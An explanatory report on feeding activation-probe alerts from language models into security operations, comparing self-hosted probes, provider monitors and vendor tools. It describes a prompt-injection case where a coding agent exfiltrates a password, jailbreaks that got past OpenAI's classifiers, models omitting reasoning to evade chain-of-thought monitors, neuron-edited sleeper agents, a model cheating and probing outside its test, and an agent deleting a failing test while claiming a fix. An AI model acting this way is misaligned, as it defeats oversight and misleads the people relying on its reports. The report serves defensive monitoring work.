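# Using alerts from inside AI models in security operations

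## What activation monitors and security operations each do

Activation monitors are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state while the model runs and score it for signs of one kind of behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or obeying instructions planted by an outsider. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for security incidents and handles any that occur. Machine-learning researchers built the monitors, while SOCs have long worked from the logs of computers, networks and user accounts.

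AI agents give organisations a reason to use activation monitors in security operations. An agent is a language model connected to software tools. It receives a task, requests an action such as running a command or reading a file (a tool call), receives the result and continues until the task is finished. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, including all its messages and tool calls. If a monitor scores a session as suspicious, someone has to find out what the agent did and decide whether to stop it, which is ordinary work for a SOC.

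### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely means anything by itself. But the lists as a whole vary with the content of the text, and a simple classifier can learn to recognize some of these differences.

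The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. To score a token, it multiplies each entry of the token's activation by that entry's weight, then adds up the products and a constant (the bias). The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen alert threshold, the monitor raises an alert.

Suppose that an activation had only three entries, (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and that the probe's weights were (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) with a bias of −1.0. Then:

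z = (1.5 × 0.8) + (−1.0 × −0.5) + (0.5 × 1.2) − 1.0 = 1.3

The logistic function turns 1.3 into a score of about 0.79. With a threshold of 0.7, this token triggers an alert. A second token with the activation (0.2, 0.4, −0.6) gives z = −1.4 and a score of about 0.20, so it does not trigger an alert.

The weights come from labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they ran prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model at Google DeepMind and saved the activations from one layer near the middle. They then adjusted the weights and bias until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. This training does not change the language model.

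An operator usually wants a verdict on a whole prompt or session, so the monitor must also combine the results for individual tokens. The basic linear probe averages the weighted sums over all tokens before it adds the bias. In the example above, the two sums are 2.3 and −0.4, their average is 0.95, and the combined score is about 0.49, which is too low to raise an alert. Averaging hides a few harmful lines in a long document in the same way. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and one of their remedies uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

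The main advantage of probes is that they add little to the computing bill. Having a second language model read every interaction could double that bill if it were as capable as the monitored model. A probe uses activations that the monitored model already computes to produce its answer, so it adds only its own arithmetic. Operators can therefore run a probe on everything and reserve a slower, more accurate second-stage review for the cases it flags. Work of this kind informed Google's use of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes in the paper examined incoming prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks, which is a narrower job than detecting that an agent has gone wrong halfway through a task.

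A probe has to run where the activations are, usually inside the serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once (such as vLLM or SGLang). Monitoring there can be inline, which allows it to stop generation from continuing, or asynchronous, which allows it to observe generation without delaying it.

A monitor's score of 0.79 does not mean a 79% chance of an attack. The training data might have been half harmful, while live traffic is almost entirely harmless, so a score that was a fair probability on the training data will be far too high on live traffic. The score also comes with no account name, machine or file attached, so an analyst who receives it alone can do very little with it.

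### How a SOC handles an ordinary alert

At 02:14 someone starts trying passwords on an employee's account, and the twelfth attempt works. The login server records the time, account, network address and result of each attempt. Collection software forwards these records to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from across the organisation, converts them to common field names and runs detection rules on them. One rule matches ten or more failed logins on one account within five minutes, followed by a success. The twelfth record completes this pattern, so the SIEM raises a medium-severity alert.

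An analyst takes the alert from the queue and begins triage, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. The analyst checks whether the employee has used this address or device before and what else the account did that night. This involves joining events from different logs that belong to the same activity, which is called correlation. If the employee was just in a hotel with a new phone and kept mistyping a new password, the analyst closes the alert as a false positive and notes the reason.

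If the account started downloading customer files at 02:16 while the employee was asleep at home, the analyst treats the alert as an incident and opens the playbook, the team's written steps for that type of incident. For a stolen account, the steps might be to disable the account, end its open connections, preserve the logs, list the files it accessed and inform the people listed in the company's policy.

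Other sensors feed the same SIEM. An intrusion detection system (IDS) inspects network traffic or hosts for signs of attack, such as a known malicious pattern or an unusual volume of data. Most connections are encrypted, so a network IDS can inspect only their addresses, times and sizes unless the organisation decrypts its own traffic. An endpoint sensor is a program on a laptop or server that records which other programs start, what started them, which files they change and which connections they open.

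All of these sources record effects. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, observes that SIEM tools date from a time when security-relevant events, such as a failed login, a strange network flow or a new process, could be observed only after they had happened. Analysts infer the purpose behind such events, and they have years of practice doing this for human intruders.

### What an AI agent adds

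A hypothetical software company runs a coding agent on its own servers. Developers give the agent tasks such as fixing a failing test, and it handles 10,000 sessions a day. About one session a day is harmful. A developer may be misusing the agent, planted text may have hijacked it, or the model may have taken an action that nobody authorised. The agent uses a service account (a login for software) that can read the company's code, run commands on build machines and download packages from the internet.

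The figure of one harmful session in 10,000 is an assumption, and there is little public evidence to check it against. In March 2026, the trade publication IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate testing, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That rate is below one in 10,000, but it counts only what OpenAI's monitor flagged. It also comes from employees' use inside one company, so a deployment that reads more text from outsiders could have a higher rate.

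With harm this rare, three measures of a monitor matter. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. Precision can be very low even when the false-positive rate is low. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the company's analysts would receive about 100 false alerts a day and at most one real one.

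Suppose a developer asks the agent to look into a bug report that an outsider wrote. The report contains an instruction to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows it, reads a configuration file that holds a database password, and sends the contents to an outside address. The company's logs show the service account using its own valid credentials to open a file it is allowed to open. They then show a build machine making an encrypted connection to a website, as it does thousands of times a day. The purpose of the session changed, but the account, permissions and tools stayed the same. The rule that caught the intruder at 02:14 has nothing to match because there was no password guessing and no malicious program.

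Azarafrooz cites a real example, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80–90% of a multi-stage intrusion. Each step looked benign by itself, but the sequence as a whole was malicious.

Conventional tools still catch some agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, once ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. In its persistent attempts to cheat, the model ran code on an external internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage. Because it came from outside AISI's systems, an ordinary alarm had a good chance of catching it. The hijacked coding agent in the example, by contrast, stays within its permissions almost to the end.

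### What each kind of evidence misses

An investigator of such a session could draw on five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | The task, and any text the agent reads along the way | Whether the agent acted on that text; misbehaviour with no harmful input behind it |
| Visible reasoning | The text a model writes while it works out what to do | Any reasoning that the model does without writing it down |
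| Tool calls | Each command, file access or web request, with its details | The purpose; harm that arises from a series of routine steps |
| Network traffic | Addresses, times and volumes | The contents of encrypted connections; anything that stays on one machine |
| Activations | Traces of what the model is computing at each token | The account, machine and files involved; effects outside the model; behaviour for which nobody has trained a probe |

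Current practice relies mainly on the middle of this table. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text, alongside traditional security or network monitoring. Activations are harder to obtain because reading them requires access to the model's internals. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) compared five research projects on different layers of monitoring, from model internals down to hardware, and concluded that no existing system connects the layers. Five projects are too few to establish this for the whole market, but they suggest that an organisation should expect to build some of the connections itself.

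Azarafrooz doubts that the SIEM is the right place for them at all. By the time a SIEM query finds an attack by an agent, he argues, the attack has already succeeded. The argument has a mathematical form. The attacker's goal G shapes the input I, the input shapes the execution E, and the execution shapes the log L. If each stage depends only on the one before it, a standard theorem (the data processing inequality) says that information about the goal can only shrink along the way:

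I(G; I) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

I(G; L), for instance, is the amount of information that the log contains about the goal. No analysis of the log can therefore recover information about the goal that the earlier stages lost.

This is a good argument for checking inputs early and for using an inline monitor wherever seconds count. It is a weaker argument against the SIEM, because the inequality concerns only the attacker's goal. A responder also has to know which machine the agent used and whether the password left the organisation, and those facts are in the logs. By the same reasoning, activations cannot carry more information about an outside attacker's goal than the input the model computes them from, but a monitor can extract that information from them with little compute. Activations may carry something extra when there is no attacker and the behaviour originates in the model, since there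 is then no malicious prompt to inspect.

### Why visible reasoning is becoming less reliable

Of the sources in the table, visible reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, comes closest to a statement of purpose. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in monitoring the chain of thought, but warned that the method lets some misbehaviour through and might not last.

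In December 2026 AISI published evidence of the decline in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The study used the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models leave content out this way in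 ordinary use.

Mathematics problems stand in here for reasoning in general, and planning a harmful action may not work quite the same way. Still, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. The researchers studied how training and model design affect a model's ability to reason without written steps and to control what its written steps contain. They call both abilities imperfect proxies, and expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. They say monitors can also examine actions and activations.

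Activation monitors may not be able to fill this gap. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, judged emerging oversight methods too immature to make up for the weakening of current ones. It also reported that future models may lack internal representations that humans can interpret. Reasoning text remains useful in the meantime, especially for detecting misbehaviour that requires long deliberation. The company with the coding agent therefore has good reason to keep collecting reasoning text and tool calls, and to treat activation scores as an additional source.

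## Who can read the activations: self-hosted models, model providers and vendors

A probe has to run where the model runs, so an organisation's options depend on who hosts the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can read every activation itself. A customer of a closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini sees only the text the model returns and whatever the provider discloses about its internal state. As a workaround, the customer can run a small open model beside the closed one, feed it the same text and monitor the small model's activations.

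The large providers run the best-documented monitors but share very little of what those monitors detect. So the hypothetical company with the coding agent would get quite different alerts depending on where its model runs.

### What a company can read on its own servers

If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can attach a hook to any layer, which is a few lines of code that copy the layer's output as the model computes it. The company can then train a probe for the behaviour it worries about, such as the agent following instructions planted in a bug report. It chooses the alert threshold and can lower it for sessions that can reach the production database. It can also keep the scores that fell below the threshold, which may matter in a later investigation. If it later trains a better probe, it can rerun the text of old sessions through the model and rescore them.

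Because the company also runs the agent, it can label each score with the session, service account and machine. A customer of a closed model has none of these controls and depends on monitors that the provider designed for its own purposes.

### The monitors inside GPT-5.6 and Gemini

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new safety system for Sol and Terra. While the model generates an answer, activation classifiers scan for patterns suggesting that it may be about to produce harmful content. If they detect one, the system pauses the text streaming to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because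 activation patterns differ between models.

OpenAI reserves this pausing system for higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers also help with routine scanning of all conversations, in which a fast first tier checks whether a message concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra, this tier combines activation classifiers with updated versions of the topic classifiers from earlier releases. If any of them flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to sort responses into categories of threat and block the high-risk ones. Luna has only the older kind of topic classifier.

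In OpenAI's evaluation, the whole chain caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, so recall on ordinary traffic could be higher. The figures do not show how much the activation classifiers contributed, and OpenAI gives no matching false-positive rate. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that they also inconvenience legitimate users, and it lets users in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

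Skilled attackers can still get past these safeguards. In every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, which are prompting methods that work across many prohibited requests. It often developed them within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which a real attacker cannot see. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

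Google's misuse probes in Gemini have the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. But their best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A bigger limitation for a customer's security team is that OpenAI and Google built these monitors to stop users from obtaining dangerous help. A classifier for cyber misuse could easily give the hijacked coding agent a low score, since its actions do not look much like writing malware or chaining exploits.

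### What a customer learns when a provider's monitor fires

The mildest sign of a provider's safety check is a delay. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a streamed response while it runs additional checks, and if a check fails, the request stops without producing any text. A delay alone makes a poor alert because slow networks often cause delays too. Even an explicit notice of a check does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

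OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to some models when a customer's traffic shows enough suspicious cybersecurity activity. Requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`, which a program can recognize. The scope of the ban depends on whether the customer sends a safety identifier, a label that marks which end user is behind each request. If the customer does, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, and every developer could lose the coding agent because of a few misused sessions. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, identifiers also let the company give customers more actionable feedback about violations.

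The closest thing to a security alert is what OpenAI's API reference calls a safety alert. Customers can retrieve it by ID with an ordinary API request. Each alert has one of four types: potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other". The first type fits the stolen database password well. The alert also includes the time, the model, and the request and response IDs, which a security team can match against its own logs.

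This record has several gaps:

- It contains no score and does not name the detector, so the customer cannot tell whether the alert came from activations, text or tool calls.
- OpenAI derives the stated reason from the alert type, so the reason tells an analyst little more than the type does. For customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain no data, the field is empty.
- A field called `request_paused` shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but does not confirm that the response stopped. A responder still has to check what the agent did next.

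Anthropic puts its notice in the response. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, when Anthropic's classifiers intervene, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", along with a category and an explanation. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, the turn ends and the session goes idle. The documentation calls the detectors "streaming classifiers", which could mean monitors of text or of activations.

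A refusal is easy to overlook in web logs because it arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success. *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists four categories of refusal: cyber, biology, building competing models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It warns that harmless work in these areas can also trigger a refusal. Programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit can read the stop reason from the final result message, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, so recording it takes little code.

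It is unclear what a Gemini customer sees when one of Google's probes fires, or whether the customer can tell that apart from any other blocked request.

Account warnings can arrive much later than any of these. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes getting a cyber abuse warning roughly a day after finishing a task in Codex. The reply to the user's appeal did not identify the prompt or the policy involved. This is one person's report, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, but a security team should not count on such a warning to stop a theft that takes minutes.

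### Getting a provider's notices into a SIEM

Refusals and error codes go to the program that made the request, so the customer has to forward them to its own SIEM. An LLM gateway, a server through which all of an organisation's model requests pass, is a convenient place to do this. Splunk, a SIEM vendor, offers an add-on that converts logs from the Bifrost and LiteLLM gateways into a standard form. Before relying on this route, a team should send a request it knows the provider will refuse and confirm that the stop reason, category and request ID all reach the SIEM.

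A SOC can learn some of what a provider's monitors find, but it sees only the final decision. The provider applies its own threshold, and usually a further check, before a refusal appears. The customer gets no record of near misses and cannot ask for a stricter threshold on a sensitive service account. A lack of refusals does not show that sessions were safe, because the monitor may not have covered the relevant behaviour.

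*The Logs We've Never Had* (2026), by the security company Mitiga, asks model providers to give customers readings of a model's internal patterns, or at least alerts derived from them, in a documented format. It responds to research in which Anthropic identified a small set of internal patterns in Claude, called the J-space, that carry much of its deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's method for reading them lists words that the model is disposed to say later, whether or not it does. When Claude read search results that contained a hidden prompt injection, the list included "injection" and "fake". As a precedent, Mitiga cites Amazon's cloud, which customers used for about seven years before Amazon introduced its audit log, CloudTrail.

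Mitiga also points out that only the provider can act between one token and the next, but an agent usually needs several tool calls to do damage. A customer who received an alert within seconds could still cancel the pending action or revoke the agent's credentials.

Mitiga sells detection based on logs, so it would benefit from a new log. Providers have reasons not to offer the feed, some of which Mitiga acknowledges: the computing cost, the protection of their intellectual property, and the risk that attackers would study the feed to learn to evade detection. For detailed scores, the risk of evasion seems the most serious, because anyone can open an account, and an attacker who could see the score for each attempt could keep rewording a prompt until the score fell. A plain alert sent only to a customer's security team would reveal much less. In September 2026, Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks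 On* reported that there was still no feed.

### Reading the same text with a second model

A customer that cannot read a closed model's activations can send the same prompts, documents and tool results to an open model and use a probe to score the open model's activations as it processes them. Carl Hurd, the technology chief of the start-up Starseer, calls the open model a canary. The customer can also send it the closed model's replies and tool calls.

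These scores describe how the canary represents the text. Call the shared text X, the closed model's activations A and the canary's activations B. The canary computes B from X and its own weights, with no input from inside the closed model. Given the text, B therefore contains no further information about A:

I(A; B | X) = 0

Suppose the closed model deliberately plants a subtle flaw in a program and writes nothing about its reasons. Its activations might show the intention, but the canary receives only the program, so it won't register a problem unless it can recognize the flaw from the code. A small model may well miss a flaw that a larger one would recognize.

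The canary's reaction could still be a reasonable guide to the closed model's, because models that have learned from similar text may react to the same bug report in similar ways. Hurd offered no evidence for this empirical claim, according to *Glass-Box Security*, an unofficial summary of his talk. For prompt injection, the similarity hardly matters, since the planted instruction is in the text and the canary only has to detect it. A canary used this way is a text classifier and should be compared with other text classifiers.

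The security company Zenity has built a classifier of this kind on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) evaluates it using 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and similar attacks. The usual method trains on part of every dataset and tests on the rest, so the test examples closely resemble the training examples. Fomin instead left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested on that, and found that the usual method overstates how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks. In a blog post on the work, Zenity Labs said a buyer would probably accept the accuracy from the usual test but not the accuracy from the stricter one.

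### What Starseer and Realm Labs offer

Two start-ups have presented activation monitoring as a product for security teams. Starseer, the smaller by known funding, announced a $2 million seed round in July 2025 and said its platform suits any model. Hurd gave the fullest public account of Starseer's methods on 3 March 2026 at [un]prompted, a conference for AI security practitioners.

Hurd proposes writing detection rules for activations in the style of YARA, a language that security teams use to describe malware. A rule refers to a concept such as file deletion. To find a reference direction *r* for the concept, an engineer runs thousands of labelled prompts through a particular model and records the activations. The rule then compares each new activation *a* with *r* in two ways:

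intent = (a · r) / (|a| |r|)

strength = (a · r) / |r|

Intent is the cosine similarity between the activation and the reference direction, which measures only how closely the two point the same way. Strength is the scalar projection, which also grows with the size of the activation. For the activation (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) from the earlier example and a reference direction of (1.5, −1.0, 0.5), intent is about 0.81 and strength is about 1.23. Doubling every entry of the activation leaves intent at 0.81 and doubles strength to 2.46.

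Hurd's example rule raises an alert when the intent to delete files exceeds 0.85 at layers 12 and 18 and its strength exceeds 0.60. Strength is supposed to remove false positives, such as a question about stealing a pen from a bank, which resembles a question about robbing one. But *Glass-Box Security* describes strength as the size of the concept relative to the whole activation. Dividing the scalar projection by the activation's length, |a|, gives the cosine similarity, which the first condition already measures. For a single token and layer, the second condition would then add nothing, because any value above 0.85 is also above 0.60. To add a separate test, the rule would have to use the undivided projection or compare values across many tokens.

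At the time of the talk there was no public version of the YARA module, and Hurd said that engineers would have to find thresholds by experiment for each model. According to the talk's abstract in Thinkst's *Glass-Box Security* (2026), deception and code leakage can be detected long before the model produces output, but Starseer has published no measurements to support this. The company has partnered with the attack-simulation firm SCYTHE, according to BriefGlance's *SCYTHE and Starseer Forge Alliance Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), but has no publicly named customer. Academic research also supports the general idea of rules over activations. *GAVEL*, a 2026 paper, combines small components such as "making a threat" and "payment processing" into rules that a team can change without retraining.

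Realm Labs has more to show. It was a 2026 finalist in the Innovation Sandbox, the start-up contest at RSAC, a large security conference, and it raised $5 million. Its product Prism is supposed to reveal a model's internal reasoning as it happens. NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox* (2026), an analysis by another security company, lists four ways to deploy it:

- analysing past conversations in batches
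- running alongside an application in real time
- blocking requests inline
- serving an open-weight model from an endpoint that collects the internal data

In Realm Labs' demonstration video, the prompt "I want to kill a child" raises the meters for violence and refusal. Adding the word "process" lowers them, because killing a child process is a routine way to stop a program. This illustrates well why internal signals might work better than a list of forbidden words, but it is one example that the company chose. Realm Labs also ran a public hacking challenge, in which more than 100 people made over 2,000 attempts by October 2025 without breaking the fourth layer of a chatbot's defences. The company reported that result itself, and it does not show how much of the protection came from reading activations.

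Prism's method is undocumented. NSFOCUS could only guess at it and thought the product would suit open models best. *Realm Labs* (2026), a profile that AI tools compiled without human validation, says the company's website names Anthropic as a customer and mentions two unnamed others. Anthropic's deputy security chief is also an adviser to Realm Labs, and the profile says Anthropic's relationship with the company may be advisory. It found no independent benchmark.

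These accounts do not describe a SIEM connector from either company for activation alerts. A buyer should ask for one, request recall and false-positive rates on the buyer's own sessions, and ask which model's activations the product reads.

### The case for hosting the model, and its costs

Hurd argues that anyone serious about using models securely needs their own infrastructure. He has a product to sell to such organisations, but he is right about access, because no other arrangement lets a security team read the activations of the model that is acting. A team that hosts its own model can also use published research directly. Mitiga notes that Anthropic has released its J-space method as open source and demonstrated it on open-weight models.

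The main drawback of self-hosting is usually the narrower choice of models, since a company can't host GPT-5.6, Claude or Gemini itself. If an open model does the work noticeably worse, better monitoring may not make up for it. The company also has to pay for the hardware and engineers, and take over the provider's duties, including misuse checks and account enforcement.

A probe needs only a small part of the activation data a model produces. Hurd's figures for a small model with 24 layers are about 4 megabytes of activations for the first token and some 10 terabytes for a full context window, the most text the model can handle at once. If each activation has 3,000 two-byte entries, one layer produces about 600 megabytes over a 100,000-token session. Keeping only a four-byte score for each token takes about 400 kilobytes.

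Integrating a classifier can be harder than building one. By November 2024, NSFOCUS had a working classifier that read a model's internal states and cut the time for large classification jobs by about 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the company stopped developing the idea for AI security because it had difficulty fitting security products into the software its Chinese business customers use to run models.

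A host also has to make sure nobody has tampered with the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent (one with hidden malicious behaviour) by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits. Comparing the downloaded files with the developer's published checksums is an easy first step, but it will miss tampering if the developer's own copy is compromised.

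For the company with the coding agent, the options compare as follows:

| Route | Signal available | Delay | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Activations at any layer and token, with scores for any behaviour the company has a probe for | From almost none, if the monitor is inline | The company can stop generation, block a tool call or end the session |
| Closed model: refusal or error | A verdict, sometimes with a category; no score | Arrives with the response | The provider stops the response; the company can then end the session and investigate |
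| Closed model: safety alert or account warning | An alert type and request ID, or a general warning | Unclear for alerts; about a day in one user's account of a warning | The provider may block requests or restrict the account; the company can revoke the agent's credentials |
| Second open model beside a closed one | Scores for how the second model represents the text | The time the second model takes to read it | The company can hold tool calls or end the session, but cannot control the closed model from inside |

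## Choosing a monitor and checking what it detects

A company that can read its model's activations still has to decide what to look for in them, because a probe detects only the kind of behaviour it learned from examples. An agent gives it three main targets: misuse by a user, prompt injection, and misbehaviour that nobody prompted. Each target starts the investigation in a different place:

| Target | Example for the coding agent | What a monitor has to recognize | Where the response starts |
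|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a user | A developer asks for a program that steals passwords | A harmful request, or harmful help | The developer's account |
| Prompt injection | A bug report tells the agent to send out a database password | An instruction from outside content, or the agent obeying one | The planted text and the agent's credentials (the developer is a victim) |
| Unprompted misbehaviour | The agent deletes a failing test and reports that it fixed the bug | An action or report that departs from the task, with no harmful input behind it | Other sessions of the same model, since there is no attacker to find |

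The published evidence is strongest for misuse, where researchers have tested probes on thousands of long agent sessions. For prompt injection, there is good evidence that a probe can detect when an agent has read planted instructions, but much less evidence that it can detect when the agent obeys them. The evidence on unprompted misbehaviour is thin and comes mostly from small test sets or models that researchers had encouraged to misbehave.

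### How the Iris Cyber Probe works

In November 2026 Reflection AI, the developer of a language model called Beam, published a probe that detects cyber misuse of Beam. As Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe it, the Iris Cyber Probe scores every token in four steps:

1. It takes the 5,120 activations that enter one layer of Beam (block 26, counting from zero).
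2. A small neural network compresses them into 64 numbers.
3. A recurrent network uses those 64 numbers to update a memory of 128 numbers, which it carries from token to token through the session.
4. A weighted sum of the memory goes through the logistic function, as in a linear probe, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

The memory is the main difference from a linear probe. Reflection uses a design called minGRU, in which each entry *m* of the memory changes by a simple rule:

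m_new = (1 − g) × m_old + g × c

The network uses the current token's 64 numbers to compute the gate *g*, between 0 and 1, and the candidate value *c*. The closer *g* is to 1, the more *c* replaces what is in memory. Suppose a memory entry is 2.0 after a harmful request, and higher values of this entry raise the score. A routine token with g = 0.05 and c = 0 lowers the entry only to 1.9. If the model then refuses, a token in the refusal might have g = 0.8 and c = −1, which lowers the entry to −0.42. The score can therefore stay high through routine text and fall quickly once the model refuses.

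The whole probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, against roughly 501 billion in Beam, and it slowed Beam only slightly in Reflection's serving tests.

### Why it learns from chunks

Reflection trained the probe on about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 sessions. A chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation. A language model divided each session into chunks, then answered a fixed set of questions about Reflection's cyber policy for each one. If the model's uncertain answers led to conflicting verdicts, Reflection left the chunk unlabelled and used it only as context.

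An agent session can contain a harmful request, a refusal and a long stretch of ordinary work. If the only label is "harmful" for the whole session, a probe can do well in training by scoring high almost anywhere in it. Chunk labels penalize a high score on the refusal as well as a low score on the request. Within each chunk, the training puts most of its weight on the highest-scoring tokens:

chunk loss = Σ αₜ × ℓ(sₜ, y), where αₜ is proportional to e^(sₜ/0.1)

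Here sₜ is a token's score before the logistic function, *y* is the chunk's label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A token with s = 2.0 gets about 148 times the weight of a token with s = 1.5. A few high-scoring tokens are therefore enough to identify a harmful chunk, while training on a harmless chunk lowers the score of whichever token is closest to causing a false alarm.

To measure the benefit, Reflection compared pairs of probes that differed only in whether they were trained on chunk labels or session labels. Its measure was partial AUROC. Full AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The partial version covers only false-positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that, as with full AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, chunk labels raised partial AUROC from 0.641 to 0.900 for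 harmful requests and from 0.614 to 0.863 for harmful assistance. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947).

Chunk labels are therefore worth collecting if someone will act on the location of an alert. An analyst who knows which request set off the monitor can go straight to the tool calls that followed it. The location is still approximate. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the final probe's first alert came before or within the first harmful chunk in 66% and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert.

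### How it compares with text monitors

The test set had 6,282 sessions with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Just over half came from deployment data, and the rest came from Reflection's automated attack campaign and two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. Reflection compared the probe with text monitors, which are language models that read each chunk with its preceding context and rate how harmful the chunk is. One of them was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection set each monitor's thresholds on separate validation sessions, aiming to flag at most 5% or 1% of the harmless ones.

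| Result on the test set | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

At the 5% setting, the probe leads by 20 percentage points in locating harm, but a team that only wants to know which sessions to open would see little difference between the two monitors. At the stricter 1% setting, which a SOC is more likely to need, the probe is also clearly better at identifying harmful sessions. The best text monitor at that setting, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught 73.3% of them.

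The probe also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3 did. Most of these errors are less of a concern because they occurred in sessions that did contain harm. The probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless sessions. When Reflection's researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many seemed harmful, which suggests that those chunks were mislabeled.

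In one of Reflection's examples, a user presents a job as the routine retirement of a billing system. After some harmless checks, the user asks the agent to overwrite the financial records with random data so that nobody can recover them. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's response, but Kimi K3 flagged neither. It gave them harmfulness scores of 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73. Reflection selected this example, so it doesn't show how much the probe adds in general.

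The comparison may favour the probe because the same labelling process produced the training and test labels. The probe could learn that process's patterns from a million examples, while the text monitors had only a prompt that set out the policy. A text monitor trained on the same labels might close much of the gap. The 93.1% also measures agreement with a language model's judgement, and Reflection built the model, the probe and the test.

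Earlier work was less favourable to probes. In 2025 Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an error measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. The probe's error was 2.64% and Gemini's was 2.04%. The probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, against 14% for Gemini, but only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, against 8.7%. When the researchers used the probe first and sent Gemini only the 8% of prompts where the probe's scores were least certain, the error was lower than with either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

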